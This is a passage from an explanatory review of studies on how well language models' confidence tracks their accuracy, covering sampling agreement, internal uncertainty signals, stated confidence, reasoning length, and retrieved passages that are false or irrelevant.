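This is probably compatible with Welch and colleagues' finding that reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 of their comparisons, although the two results seem to conflict. In the Gemma 3 example, the model's direct answers agreed far more often than they were right, so a drop in agreement brought confidence closer to accuracy. A base model's agreement already matches its accuracy when it answers directly, so reasoning can only make the match worse.

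#### Testing the explanation

If the theory is right, a model should be calibrated when it can predict its own answers in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. They used the school-level mathematics problems and five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, each with all three answer styles, for 15 combinations. For each combination, they sampled 50 answers per problem and trained an adapter to produce the final answers straight from the question, each as often as the model gave it, whether or not it was correct. In the reasoning case, the adapter had to produce the final answer without doing any of the reasoning.

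Calibration was good where the adapters succeeded and poor where they failed. But most of the failures were reasoning cases, so the pattern largely repeats the finding that reasoning harms calibration. A more informative failure involved the smallest model, which was poorly calibrated when it answered in full sentences without reasoning. Its adapter also had trouble predicting its answers. The theory implies that these two problems occur together, but this is only one case.

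The test needs no answer key because it compares the model only with itself. In principle, a developer could use it to find the kinds of question on which a base model's agreement is unreliable.

These results apply to agreement at temperature 1, which took 50 answers per question to measure. They don't cover stated confidence, which the researchers left for future work. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues note in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) that most earlier work on confidence in meanings measured discrimination and neglected calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration but not discrimination, so their results don't establish how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

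### Signals of knowing and not knowing

Even if a post-trained model's probabilities are miscalibrated, it may still have some internal signal of whether it knows an answer. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, a 2026 ICML study, found directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing a token) that tracked how uncertain it was between the options on factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other question sets, to the model's stated confidence, and to its decisions about whether to answer or hand the question to someone else.

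Pushing the activations along these directions changed how often the model handed questions over, so the signal can influence behaviour. Removing the directions had a weaker and less consistent effect, so the model probably has other ways of reaching the same decision.

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used models' behaviour, rather than their stated confidence, to test whether they could tell which questions they could answer correctly. In his Delegate Game, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and had to maximise the team's score. Each model had already answered the same questions in an ordinary test. If it could tell which ones it was able to answer, it would tend to give its teammate those it had got wrong.

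Many models did this, and newer ones did it more, but the effect was weak. Ackerman controlled for visible clues to a question's difficulty, such as its topic and length. On a scale where 1 means a model delegated exactly the questions it had got wrong, the highest score among 17 models was 0.3. When he instead compared delegation with the uncertainty in the models' token probabilities, the highest score was nearly 0.5. The models therefore made some use of their internal uncertainty, and the effect was weak partly because that uncertainty was a mediocre guide to whether they were right.

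The visible clues, including the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, often predicted delegation at least as well. Nearly 30% of the clues that significantly affected delegation pushed it the wrong way. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the stronger partner could have achieved alone, and it did so on two of the question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 points.

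#### Facts and reasoning questions

Early results from the Delegate Game suggested that models judge their ability to solve problems better than their knowledge of facts. According to *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the project, 8 of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 2 did so on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. One might expect the opposite, because people often feel at once whether they know a fact.

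But only the science questions were multiple choice. When Ackerman wrote multiple-choice versions of the factual questions and open-ended versions of the science questions, he found no significant difference between the two subjects in how well delegation tracked what a model knew. The original gap came partly from the question format and partly from some models delegating too much or changing correct answers during the game.

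So models seem to judge their answers to factual questions about as accurately as their answers to reasoning questions. That doesn't prove that they use the same signal for both, since two different signals could be equally weak. Most of the models answered the science questions immediately, so the result concerns questions that call for reasoning, not answers reached through written reasoning.

#### What the signal measures

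Confidence is less useful if it is just as high for false beliefs as for true ones. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions that they answered without reasoning. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers read this confidence from the models' activations instead of their text.

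How well the models had learned to judge their own accuracy depended on the question. On arithmetic problems similar to the training problems, one model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical topics that were absent from its training, its confidence correlated 0.94 with how consistently it chose one option and only 0.81 with its accuracy. On questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option, its accuracy was close to zero, but its confidence was often high and never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

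Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may have no internal way to detect an error it makes consistently, because a firmly learned falsehood can produce the same signal as a firmly learned truth. This might also help explain why models with outdated memory are overconfident. If Yax and colleagues are right, better self-assessment won't catch such errors, and finding them takes outside information. In one example from Kadavath and colleagues, outside information sharply raised a model's confidence. Their largest model predicted an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about Idaho's rodeo hall of fame.

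### The confidence that current models state

An internal signal helps users only if it affects the confidence the model states, and in small models it often doesn't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities is a much better guide. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal direction related to being correct was at right angles to the one related to stated confidence, so a model could change one without changing the other. This seems to conflict with the Llama study, in which directions for uncertainty carried over to stated confidence. However, the two studies looked for somewhat different things, and the relationship may vary from model to model.

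Large models do better, though not uniformly. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 without tools on 750 questions from TriviaQA, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Both companies have since released newer models. The models stated their confidence before attempting each question and again after answering it. The table gives the results for confidence stated after answering.

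| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 19.4 points | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 31.5 points | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 28.6 points | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 7.7 points | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 10.8 points | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 47.2 points | 0.70 |

Both models were best calibrated on trivia, but trivia was not where their confidence was best at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. GPT-5.4's AUROC on trivia was 0.61, only a little better than chance. A recalibration map could correct the model's average overconfidence on trivia, but an overseer would still have trouble deciding which answers to check.

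The trivia answers in this test were not pure recall, because the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The confidence stated beforehand is closer to a test of memory, since the models had instructions not to solve the problem yet. On trivia it was almost as good as the later confidence, with an ECE of 19.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 7.1 for Claude, and an AUROC of 0.57 and 0.66. Answering first made a larger difference in mathematics, where Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.79. Having an answer to look at seems to help a model considerably in judging whether it has solved a problem, but only a little in judging whether it has remembered a fact correctly.

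*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also found Claude Sonnet 4.6 well calibrated on factual questions. The model's confidence was close to its accuracy at both the first and fifth turns of a conversation. On technical questions at the fifth turn, it stated about 95% confidence but was right about 80% of the time.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise mathematics, word lookup and things nobody could know. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by guessing at random and stating their true chance of being right. Few of the questions test ordinary factual knowledge, so the results are better evidence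 about models' stated confidence in general than about recall.

Trivia tests may also make confidence in recalled answers look more reliable than it is, because TriviaQA is an old public benchmark about widely discussed facts. Kale translated the three question sets into Marathi, an Indian language, and found that calibration stayed much the same. He then tested the models on 201 new questions about local events, which Marathi speakers had written from regional news published before the models' training ended. Confidence was substantially less reliable on these questions. Since translation had made little difference, the likely reason is that the models had seen much less text about these events. The models also remained highly confident in invented answers after they had a chance to review them. An overseer who has checked a model's confidence on general knowledge would need to check it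 again before relying on it for local or specialised facts.

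## Does step-by-step reasoning make confidence more reliable?

In 2025, researchers reported that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary assistants, but also that longer reasoning makes models more overconfident. These results come from different comparisons, so they conflict less than they seem to.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same four underlying models, all with 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of short factual questions and four of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure in the main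 results.

The ordinary assistants were often very overconfident. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence ranges. R1-Distill, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, used more of the scale. Its confidence closely matched its accuracy above 60%, though it rarely gave confidence below 55%. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement in every pair. On NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (20.9 against 24.6 points) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

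The count of 33 is slightly less reliable than it appears. The main tables give identical figures, to three decimal places, for QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3. One set is presumably a copying error, which leaves 30 reliable comparisons, of which the reasoning models won 27. The count also leaves out ECE on the multiple-choice questions. Including it would remove one more win, because R1-Distill had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5 on one of the mathematics sets.

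How the models are asked for their confidence matters more. In further tests on the factual questions, the models gave either a verbal label alone, such as "highly likely", or a plain number, such as 0.95. Separate figures are available for Qwen3, the only pair that compares the same model with thinking off and on. The table shows the results for NonambigQA, with ordinary reasoning before each arrow and long reasoning after it.

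| Pair | ECE, labels | ECE, numbers | AUROC, labels | AUROC, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 25.9 → 21.9 | 37.4 → 38.0 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.77 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 22.2 → 14.3 | 21.7 → 30.6 | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.78 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 29.5 → 30.2 | 35.7 → 33.0 | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 37.0 → 24.6 | 37.9 → 38.0 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.66 → 0.73 |

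When the models gave their confidence as numbers, long reasoning changed the ECE little in three pairs and made it much worse in the GLM pair, where accuracy fell by 8 points. But AUROC rose in every pair with both ways of asking, and did so on TriviaQA too. Better discrimination therefore looks like the more consistent benefit. It is also more useful, because a recalibration map can repair poor calibration but can't add discrimination.

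### Which part of the reasoning helps?

Yoon and colleagues told every model, including the ordinary assistants, to reason step by step before answering. They therefore compared fairly short, direct reasoning, rather than recall, with what they call slow thinking, in which a model considers alternatives, checks its work and revises earlier conclusions.

To find out when confidence improved, the researchers stopped each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and its confidence. When asked which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500, R1-Distill correctly answered Cleisthenes at every point. Its confidence rose when the model added a detail about the council, fell when the model mentioned Pericles, and rose again after the model ruled him out.

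Across the factual questions, the reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the reasoning went on, while their answers changed little. The ordinary assistants showed no consistent improvement. On NonambigQA, they had their best Brier scores before they had done any reasoning at all. For these assistants, confidence after short reasoning was no more reliable than confidence after recall. (*CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before and after reasoning as two different quantities, the chance of solving the question and the chance that this particular answer is right.)

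The researchers then edited R1-Distill's reasoning and had the model answer again from the edited text. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning the model had in front of it | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.7% | 4.2 points | 0.78 |
| No assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 6.3 points | 0.76 |
| No expressions of doubt | 72.6% | 10.9 points | 0.84 |
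| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 16.1 points | 0.73 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 15.0 points | 0.69 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised the ECE to about the same level as with no reasoning, although accuracy hardly changed. The same happened on NonambigQA, where the ECE was 19.5 points with the full reasoning, 34.1 without alternatives and backtracking, and 35.9 with no reasoning. Thinking explicitly about confidence made much less difference. Exploring the question seems to matter more than reflecting on how sure the model is.

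Taking out phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and most of the 95% answers were right while most of the 65% answers were wrong. The expressions of doubt had improved calibration by lowering the model's confidence, but they had also made that confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

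The edits overlap, however. In one of the paper's examples, removing the alternatives from a long, hesitant passage about which country awards the Order of the Elephant leaves three plain sentences about Denmark, and also removes every "I think". The rise in ECE from 4.2 to 16.1 points therefore includes the effect of removing doubt, and the alternatives themselves may account only for the part above 10.9. The model was also working from text that GPT-4.1 had rewritten, and it might never have reasoned that way by itself.

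In another experiment, which involved no editing, the researchers prompted three ordinary assistants with three examples of R1-Distill's slow thinking on other questions. All three assistants then did better on every measure of confidence on both factual sets. GLM-4 improved most. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 to 2.9 points and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while its accuracy rose by less than 2 points. Since only the prompt changed, the training that produces reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. The assistants may have copied the examples' cautious tone as well as their way of exploring a question, but a cautious tone alone would not obviously improve AUROC.

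*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models on six benchmarks. Training models to think made them correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often. Admitting uncertainty was sometimes associated with wrong answers, as a user would want, but often it had no relation to whether the answer was right. Where there is no relation, lowering confidence because of the written doubt does not make that confidence more informative.

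### Does longer reasoning help further?

Yoon and colleagues tested whether additional slow thinking helps further. They added the word "Wait" to the end of a model's reasoning, which made it continue. This did not consistently make the model's confidence more reliable, and they concluded that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity.

Mei and colleagues found that a larger thinking budget improved calibration where it raised accuracy. For OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, going from the low to the high budget raised accuracy on GPQA by an average of 10.8 points and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, because otherwise the ECE would have fallen as much as accuracy rose. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, average accuracy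 and ECE changed little.

On SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, while the expected calibration error (ECE) rose considerably more. The same researchers also found that confidence rose on questions the models got wrong at every reasoning budget, but the rise in ECE is better evidence of harm because it takes both right and wrong answers into account.

Reasoning effort made less difference to a later model, GPT-5. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, its ECE was 7.8 points at low effort, 6.7 at standard effort and 7.6 at high effort, with accuracy between 75% and 77% throughout. Those differences are well within the variation between runs. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, and was 0.121 at high effort, so moderate reasoning may have helped a little. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, and their developers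 may have trained them to reason differently.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models expressed their confidence by giving, for each statistic, a range that should have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its effort setting.

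Across the nine reasoning models, more effort widened the ranges relative to the estimates, but the ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often. The two models without reasoning were about as overconfident. The choice of model mattered far more than the effort setting. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Hobor and colleagues also cite OpenEstimate, a benchmark of similar estimates, where changing the reasoning effort of six leading models had little effect.

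The models answered different sets of questions at each effort setting, which weakens the comparison between settings. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid response to 89% of the questions at low effort because it used up its budget before answering, but it answered all of them at high effort. Gemini 3 Pro's invalid responses fell from 21.5% to none. Both models seem to have answered mostly easier questions at low effort, which could hide a benefit of thinking longer.

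The errors were at least systematic enough to correct. The researchers used 30% of the questions to measure how far off each model's ranges were, then made the ranges several times wider. On the remaining questions, most models' widened ranges contained the true answer close to 95% of the time. An overseer who wants usable ranges would gain more from this kind of correction than from a higher effort setting.

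#### Can a model talk itself into a wrong answer?

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which reasoning could cause overconfidence. In this account, a model settles on a hypothesis in its first few tokens. Because each later token depends on the text before it, the rest of the reasoning tends to support that hypothesis. The model then treats this one-sided text as evidence and becomes more confident. The paper shows that, under these assumptions, confidence rises as the reasoning gets longer while accuracy stays the same.

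Their experiment does not support this account well. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 47 trick questions with four levels of instruction, from answering directly to exploring several approaches. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most, so reasoning must have led the model to better answers on many questions. Average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy roughly halved, from 49 to 25 points.

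The paper's ECE figures show a different pattern, with 4.4 points for no reasoning, 10.4 for light reasoning and 1.5 for heavy reasoning. The 1.5-point figure can't be right for the same answers that produced a 25-point overall gap with heavy reasoning. In the overall gap, overconfidence in one group of answers can cancel underconfidence in another, but ECE counts both, so it can never be smaller than that gap. Only 42% of the responses were usable, and the researchers warn that this share may have differed between reasoning levels.

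The mechanism may still operate on questions where a model never finds the right answer, which would fit the SimpleQA result. Something similar may happen when a model starts from an invented fact. Its reasoning can then be valid at every step and still end in a wrong answer. *TRAPSBench* classified the confident answers that six vision-language models gave to questions they could not answer from a video. Between 87% and 99% of those answers relied on things that were not in the video.

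### Having a model criticise its own reasoning

A model can also use extra computation to check a finished chain of thought. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of a model the reasoning from the model's first attempt and asked it how likely the original answer was to be right, without letting it change the answer.

In one example, the model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 from rough biographical dates and stated 75% confidence. On review, it listed the weaknesses of this reasoning and lowered its confidence to 20%. The correct year was 1969.

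Asking the three tested models neutrally to reconsider slightly increased their average ECE, while telling them to look for flaws usually reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA. However, only o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident and gave nearly twice as many answers a confidence of 90–95%. Mei and colleagues could only suggest that some undisclosed detail of Claude's design was responsible.

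Even the improvement in the other two models may not mean that they had found their mistakes. A request to look for flaws could lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would reduce the ECE of any overconfident model. AUROC could separate the two possibilities, but the researchers measured only calibration. On StrategyQA, which was easier for the models, the harshest version of the request slightly raised the average ECE, as one would expect if it made the models more cautious about everything.

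### Guessing how confident experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) drew the most negative conclusion about long reasoning, but it tested how well models could guess experts' confidence, not how confident the models were in their own answers. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), experts label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels from 300 sentences and had models guess them. They counted a model as overconfident if its guesses were higher on average than the experts' labels.

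A model could be overconfident in this sense and still accurately estimate how often its guesses are right. Suppose it guesses "high" for many sentences and gives each guess a 45% chance of being right. If 45% of those guesses are right, its confidence is calibrated, even if the experts' label was lower every time it was wrong. The researchers did not ask for these estimates.

Thinking longer also had a less regular effect than the paper's title implies. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly with no thinking budget and 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, a difference of only ten sentences. Accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, then recovered to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% with no budget and by 21% with 384 tokens. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, its overestimate rose from 16% to 36% by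 320 tokens. Most of the increase in overestimation therefore came within the first few hundred tokens of thinking, which is short for a reasoning model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 48.7% of the sentences correctly from memory and reasoning, and 89.3% when it could search the web. Lacombe and colleagues concluded that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But they took the sentences from public reports that print the label in brackets after each one, and the paper describes no step to prevent a search from returning the original sentence with its label. The improvement may mean only that the model could look up the answers.

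In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, the answers were much harder to look up because the researchers had calculated the statistics from raw data and the exact figures were not published. Web search made the estimates significantly worse overall. The median error increased by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2, which was the weakest of the four models when tested without search, may have improved. Both experiments measured accuracy, so neither shows whether search makes a model's confidence more reliable.

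### Comparing models and comparing settings

Some of the disagreement about reasoning comes from the choice of comparison. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested this directly, using agreement confidence on multiple-choice questions. Switching reasoning off in the same model made agreement slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in one group of question sets and from 0.81 to 0.87 in another. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the differences were smaller in the first group and similar to the 8-billion-parameter model's in the second. But in a comparison of separate reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning models did very slightly better.

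Reasoning ought to have had an advantage here, because higher accuracy raises the best possible AUROC on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows 60% and guesses the other 40%, of which it gets a quarter right by luck. No signal from the model can tell those lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. The best possible AUROC is then:

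(60/70) × 1 + (10/70) × 0.5 ≈ 0.93

At 85% accuracy, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.97. In all four comparisons within a model, the AUROC was further below this limit with reasoning than without it. But the differences are small. Answering without reasoning came closer to the limit on only three of the five question sets, and the difference was not clear on any single set.

Comparisons between separate models therefore can't settle what reasoning does within a model. The age-of-death test by Michael and colleagues has this limitation. In it, reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models. Their stated confidence also followed the true probabilities more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 against 0.48, and they rounded to multiples of 5% less often. But the two groups overlapped. As the questions got harder, overconfidence grew less in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which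 the researchers counted as a chat model, than in Claude Sonnet 4, which they counted as a reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason before answering, so the groups don't cleanly separate models that can reason from models that can't.

Reasoning models also differ widely in how well calibrated they are. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 12 to 13 points on proof tasks for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and above 20 for every other model. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had an ECE of 27 points. Claude Opus 4.5 was better calibrated, though it was right only 41% of the time. Knowing only that an answer came from a reasoning model is therefore little help to an overseer deciding how far to trust its confidence.

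The effect of reasoning depends on which kind of confidence is measured, even when the models and questions stay the same. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning tended to make token probability worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but did not affect every kind of confidence equally. The effect also depends on how well calibrated the model was beforehand. Reasoning makes base models underconfident on mathematics problems, but it could improve the calibration of an overconfident assistant. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved discrimination, but they measured stated confidence, so their result does not contradict these findings.

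### Why the task might matter

The clearest case of longer reasoning reducing overconfidence comes from tasks with many solutions. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every valid course timetable under a set of constraints, or every group of numbers that adds up to a target. The models then stated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared it with the share of all solutions the model had found.

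With short reasoning, the ECE was above 78 points for all three model families. The models found few solutions but were highly confident in their lists. Long reasoning cut the ECE by at least 18 points in every family and brought it below 10 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. Some of the remaining error may come from the question, since a model could be very sure that its listed solutions are valid without being sure that it has found them all.

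Only one of the three pairs, Qwen3-8B with thinking off and on, used the same model. With thinking on, it still found only 10% of the timetables and had an ECE of 77 points. Stopping models partway through their reasoning was a better test of thinking time. The longer they had reasoned, the more solutions they had found and the less confident they were. Adding a remark that there might be other solutions also helped models that reasoned briefly find more of them, and slightly reduced their overconfidence.

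Guan and colleagues suggest that overconfident models settle too early on a narrow line of thought. They found some support for this in how one model's attention spread over its text, but a simpler explanation is that further reasoning on this task gives a model direct evidence about whether its list is complete. When a model has listed five timetables and then finds a sixth, it learns that its earlier list was incomplete.

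A model that doesn't know the year of a commission can't get new evidence about it by thinking. It may remember something that makes its guess less plausible, which could be why slow thinking helped on the factual questions in the study by Yoon and colleagues. After that, more reasoning may only add text that agrees with the guess, as seems to have happened on SimpleQA. In arithmetic, reasoning can provide some evidence, because a model can check a sum by doing it another way.

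This would reconcile most of the results on stated confidence, but it is still a conjecture. None of these studies tested the same models with amounts of reasoning ranging from none to very long, on factual questions, calculations and lists of solutions, while asking for confidence in the same way. Until someone does, an overseer who changes a model's thinking budget should measure its confidence again on the questions it will have to answer.

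## How does retrieved text change confidence?

Retrieval (also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) can give a model facts that it could not work out by reasoning. But the model has to judge whether the retrieved passages are relevant, sufficient to answer the question, and true, and weigh them against what it learned in training. If it gets one of these judgements wrong, it may be just as confident as if it had got them all right.

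Suppose search software returns three passages for the Apollo 11 question. One dates the landing to Sunday, 20 July 1969. Another describes the rocket's engines. The third, from an Australian newspaper, dates the landing to Monday, 21 July, because it was already Monday morning in Sydney.

A model that copies "Sunday" from the first passage can reasonably be very confident. The engine passage contains nothing about the day, so it shouldn't change the model's confidence. A model that treats any page about Apollo as support might go from 70% to 90% without having learned anything about the day. A model that sees only the Australian passage may answer "Monday" at 95%, since the text doesn't mention time zones. If it sees both dates, it should either explain the difference or become less confident.

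A passage that gives only the launch date, Wednesday, 16 July, isn't enough for a model to work out when the landing happened. If the passage also gives the landing as four days later, the model can work out the answer, provided it counts correctly.

### Irrelevant and false passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how stated confidence responds to such differences. They ran four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four question sets. Natural Questions contains real search queries, HotpotQA and Bamboogle require combining facts, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions. When ordinary search software fetched three Wikipedia passages per question, every model's average ECE was above 40 points, and the worst was 58. Average AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68.

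To find out why, the researchers gave each model a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two other passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written these others to be false, on topic but unhelpful, or unrelated. The researchers also tested the false and unhelpful passages without the correct one. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's averages over the four question sets. The ranges cover results with the correct passage in different positions among the three.

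| Passages | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one alone | 9.3 | 0.68 |
| Correct one and two on topic but unhelpful | 13.9–14.5 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Correct one and two unrelated | 16.2–16.4 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Correct one and two false | 44.5–52.5 | 0.43–0.60 |
| Only on-topic but unhelpful ones | 25.8 | 0.69 |
| Only unrelated ones | 27.3 | 0.74 |
| Only false ones | 77.7 | 0.42 |

False passages did by far the most damage. They changed the models' answers, but average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone on the two question sets where the researchers compared it.

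This is a severe test, because two false passages outnumber one true one. On StrategyQA, both false passages must also support the same wrong answer, since each question has only two possible answers. With the correct passage first, Llama's ECE there was 65 points and its AUROC was 0.29, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. A real search would rarely return such a bad mixture, but could easily return several pages that copied the same mistake from one another.

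Adding useless passages to the correct one made the models slightly more confident, as if more text meant more support. The effect on calibration was modest, and it varied. In a reasoning model built on the same Llama model, two unrelated passages raised the ECE by less than 2 points. Discrimination worsened more, and in Llama it fell close to chance.

One question in the study was about the home planet of the alien revealed to be Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. The correct passage gave Rigel VII, and two false ones gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama identified the conflict between the passages but hardly allowed for it in its confidence. It chose Omicron Persei 8, explaining that this was the most direct statement, and gave a confidence of 80%, which it described as moderate.

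### Rules for responding to bad passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules:

- If passages contradict one another, the model should set them aside and answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without them.
- If some passages are irrelevant, its answer and confidence should be the same as if they were absent.
- If no passage helps, it should rely on memory.

The rule about irrelevant passages is hard to dispute, but the rule about contradictions is more questionable because it can discard correct evidence. After training on the rules, Llama answered the *Simpsons* question with "Xenon Prime", which was in none of the passages, at 10% confidence. For a wrong answer, 10% is much better calibrated than 80%, but the correct planet was in the first passage. The researchers acknowledge that a contradictory passage may be correct and the model's memory out of date. They defend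 the rule as a cautious way to set confidence, not as the best way to find the answer.

To teach the rules, the researchers had each model write 96,000 responses to HotpotQA questions with different mixtures of passages. In each response, the model classified the passages, applied the rules, and gave an answer and a confidence. The researchers kept the responses that classified the passages correctly and followed the rules. For each question, they then chose the response whose confidence best matched whether its answer was correct. Further filtering left 1,945 examples, and the researchers trained each model on the ones it had written.

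They also tested the models with the rules written in the prompt but no training. Each cell in the table gives ECE in points, then AUROC, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | Trained on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1, 0.61 | 31.4, 0.67 | 26.6, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.6, 0.73 | 32.3, 0.70 | 26.4, 0.77 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 40.7, 0.66 | 37.3, 0.62 | 31.1, 0.68 |
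| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 43.7, 0.65 | 38.8, 0.57 | 34.4, 0.72 |

Stating the rules in the prompt reduced the ECE of all four models, but in three of them it made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training improved both. It also worked on passages from real search software, where Llama's ECE fell from 47.2 to 19.3 points with one of the two search methods. Training only on the answers and confidence figures, without the judgements about passages, helped less and made both R1-Distill models worse calibrated. So the models seem to have learned something about assessing passages, not just to state lower numbers.

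After training, accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points in three models but fell by about 5 in Llama, whose calibration improved the most. The models' ECEs were still above 25 points, a level Liu and colleagues call unsatisfactory. They didn't test large models, which may handle conflicting passages better.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

A model that lacks the evidence to answer can decline, which amounts to stating very low confidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how often models do this. It calls a set of passages sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so the Australian passage is sufficient for "Monday". An overseer, who usually doesn't know the right answer, can therefore still judge whether the passages are sufficient.

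The standard for sufficient text is fairly strict. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to show which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

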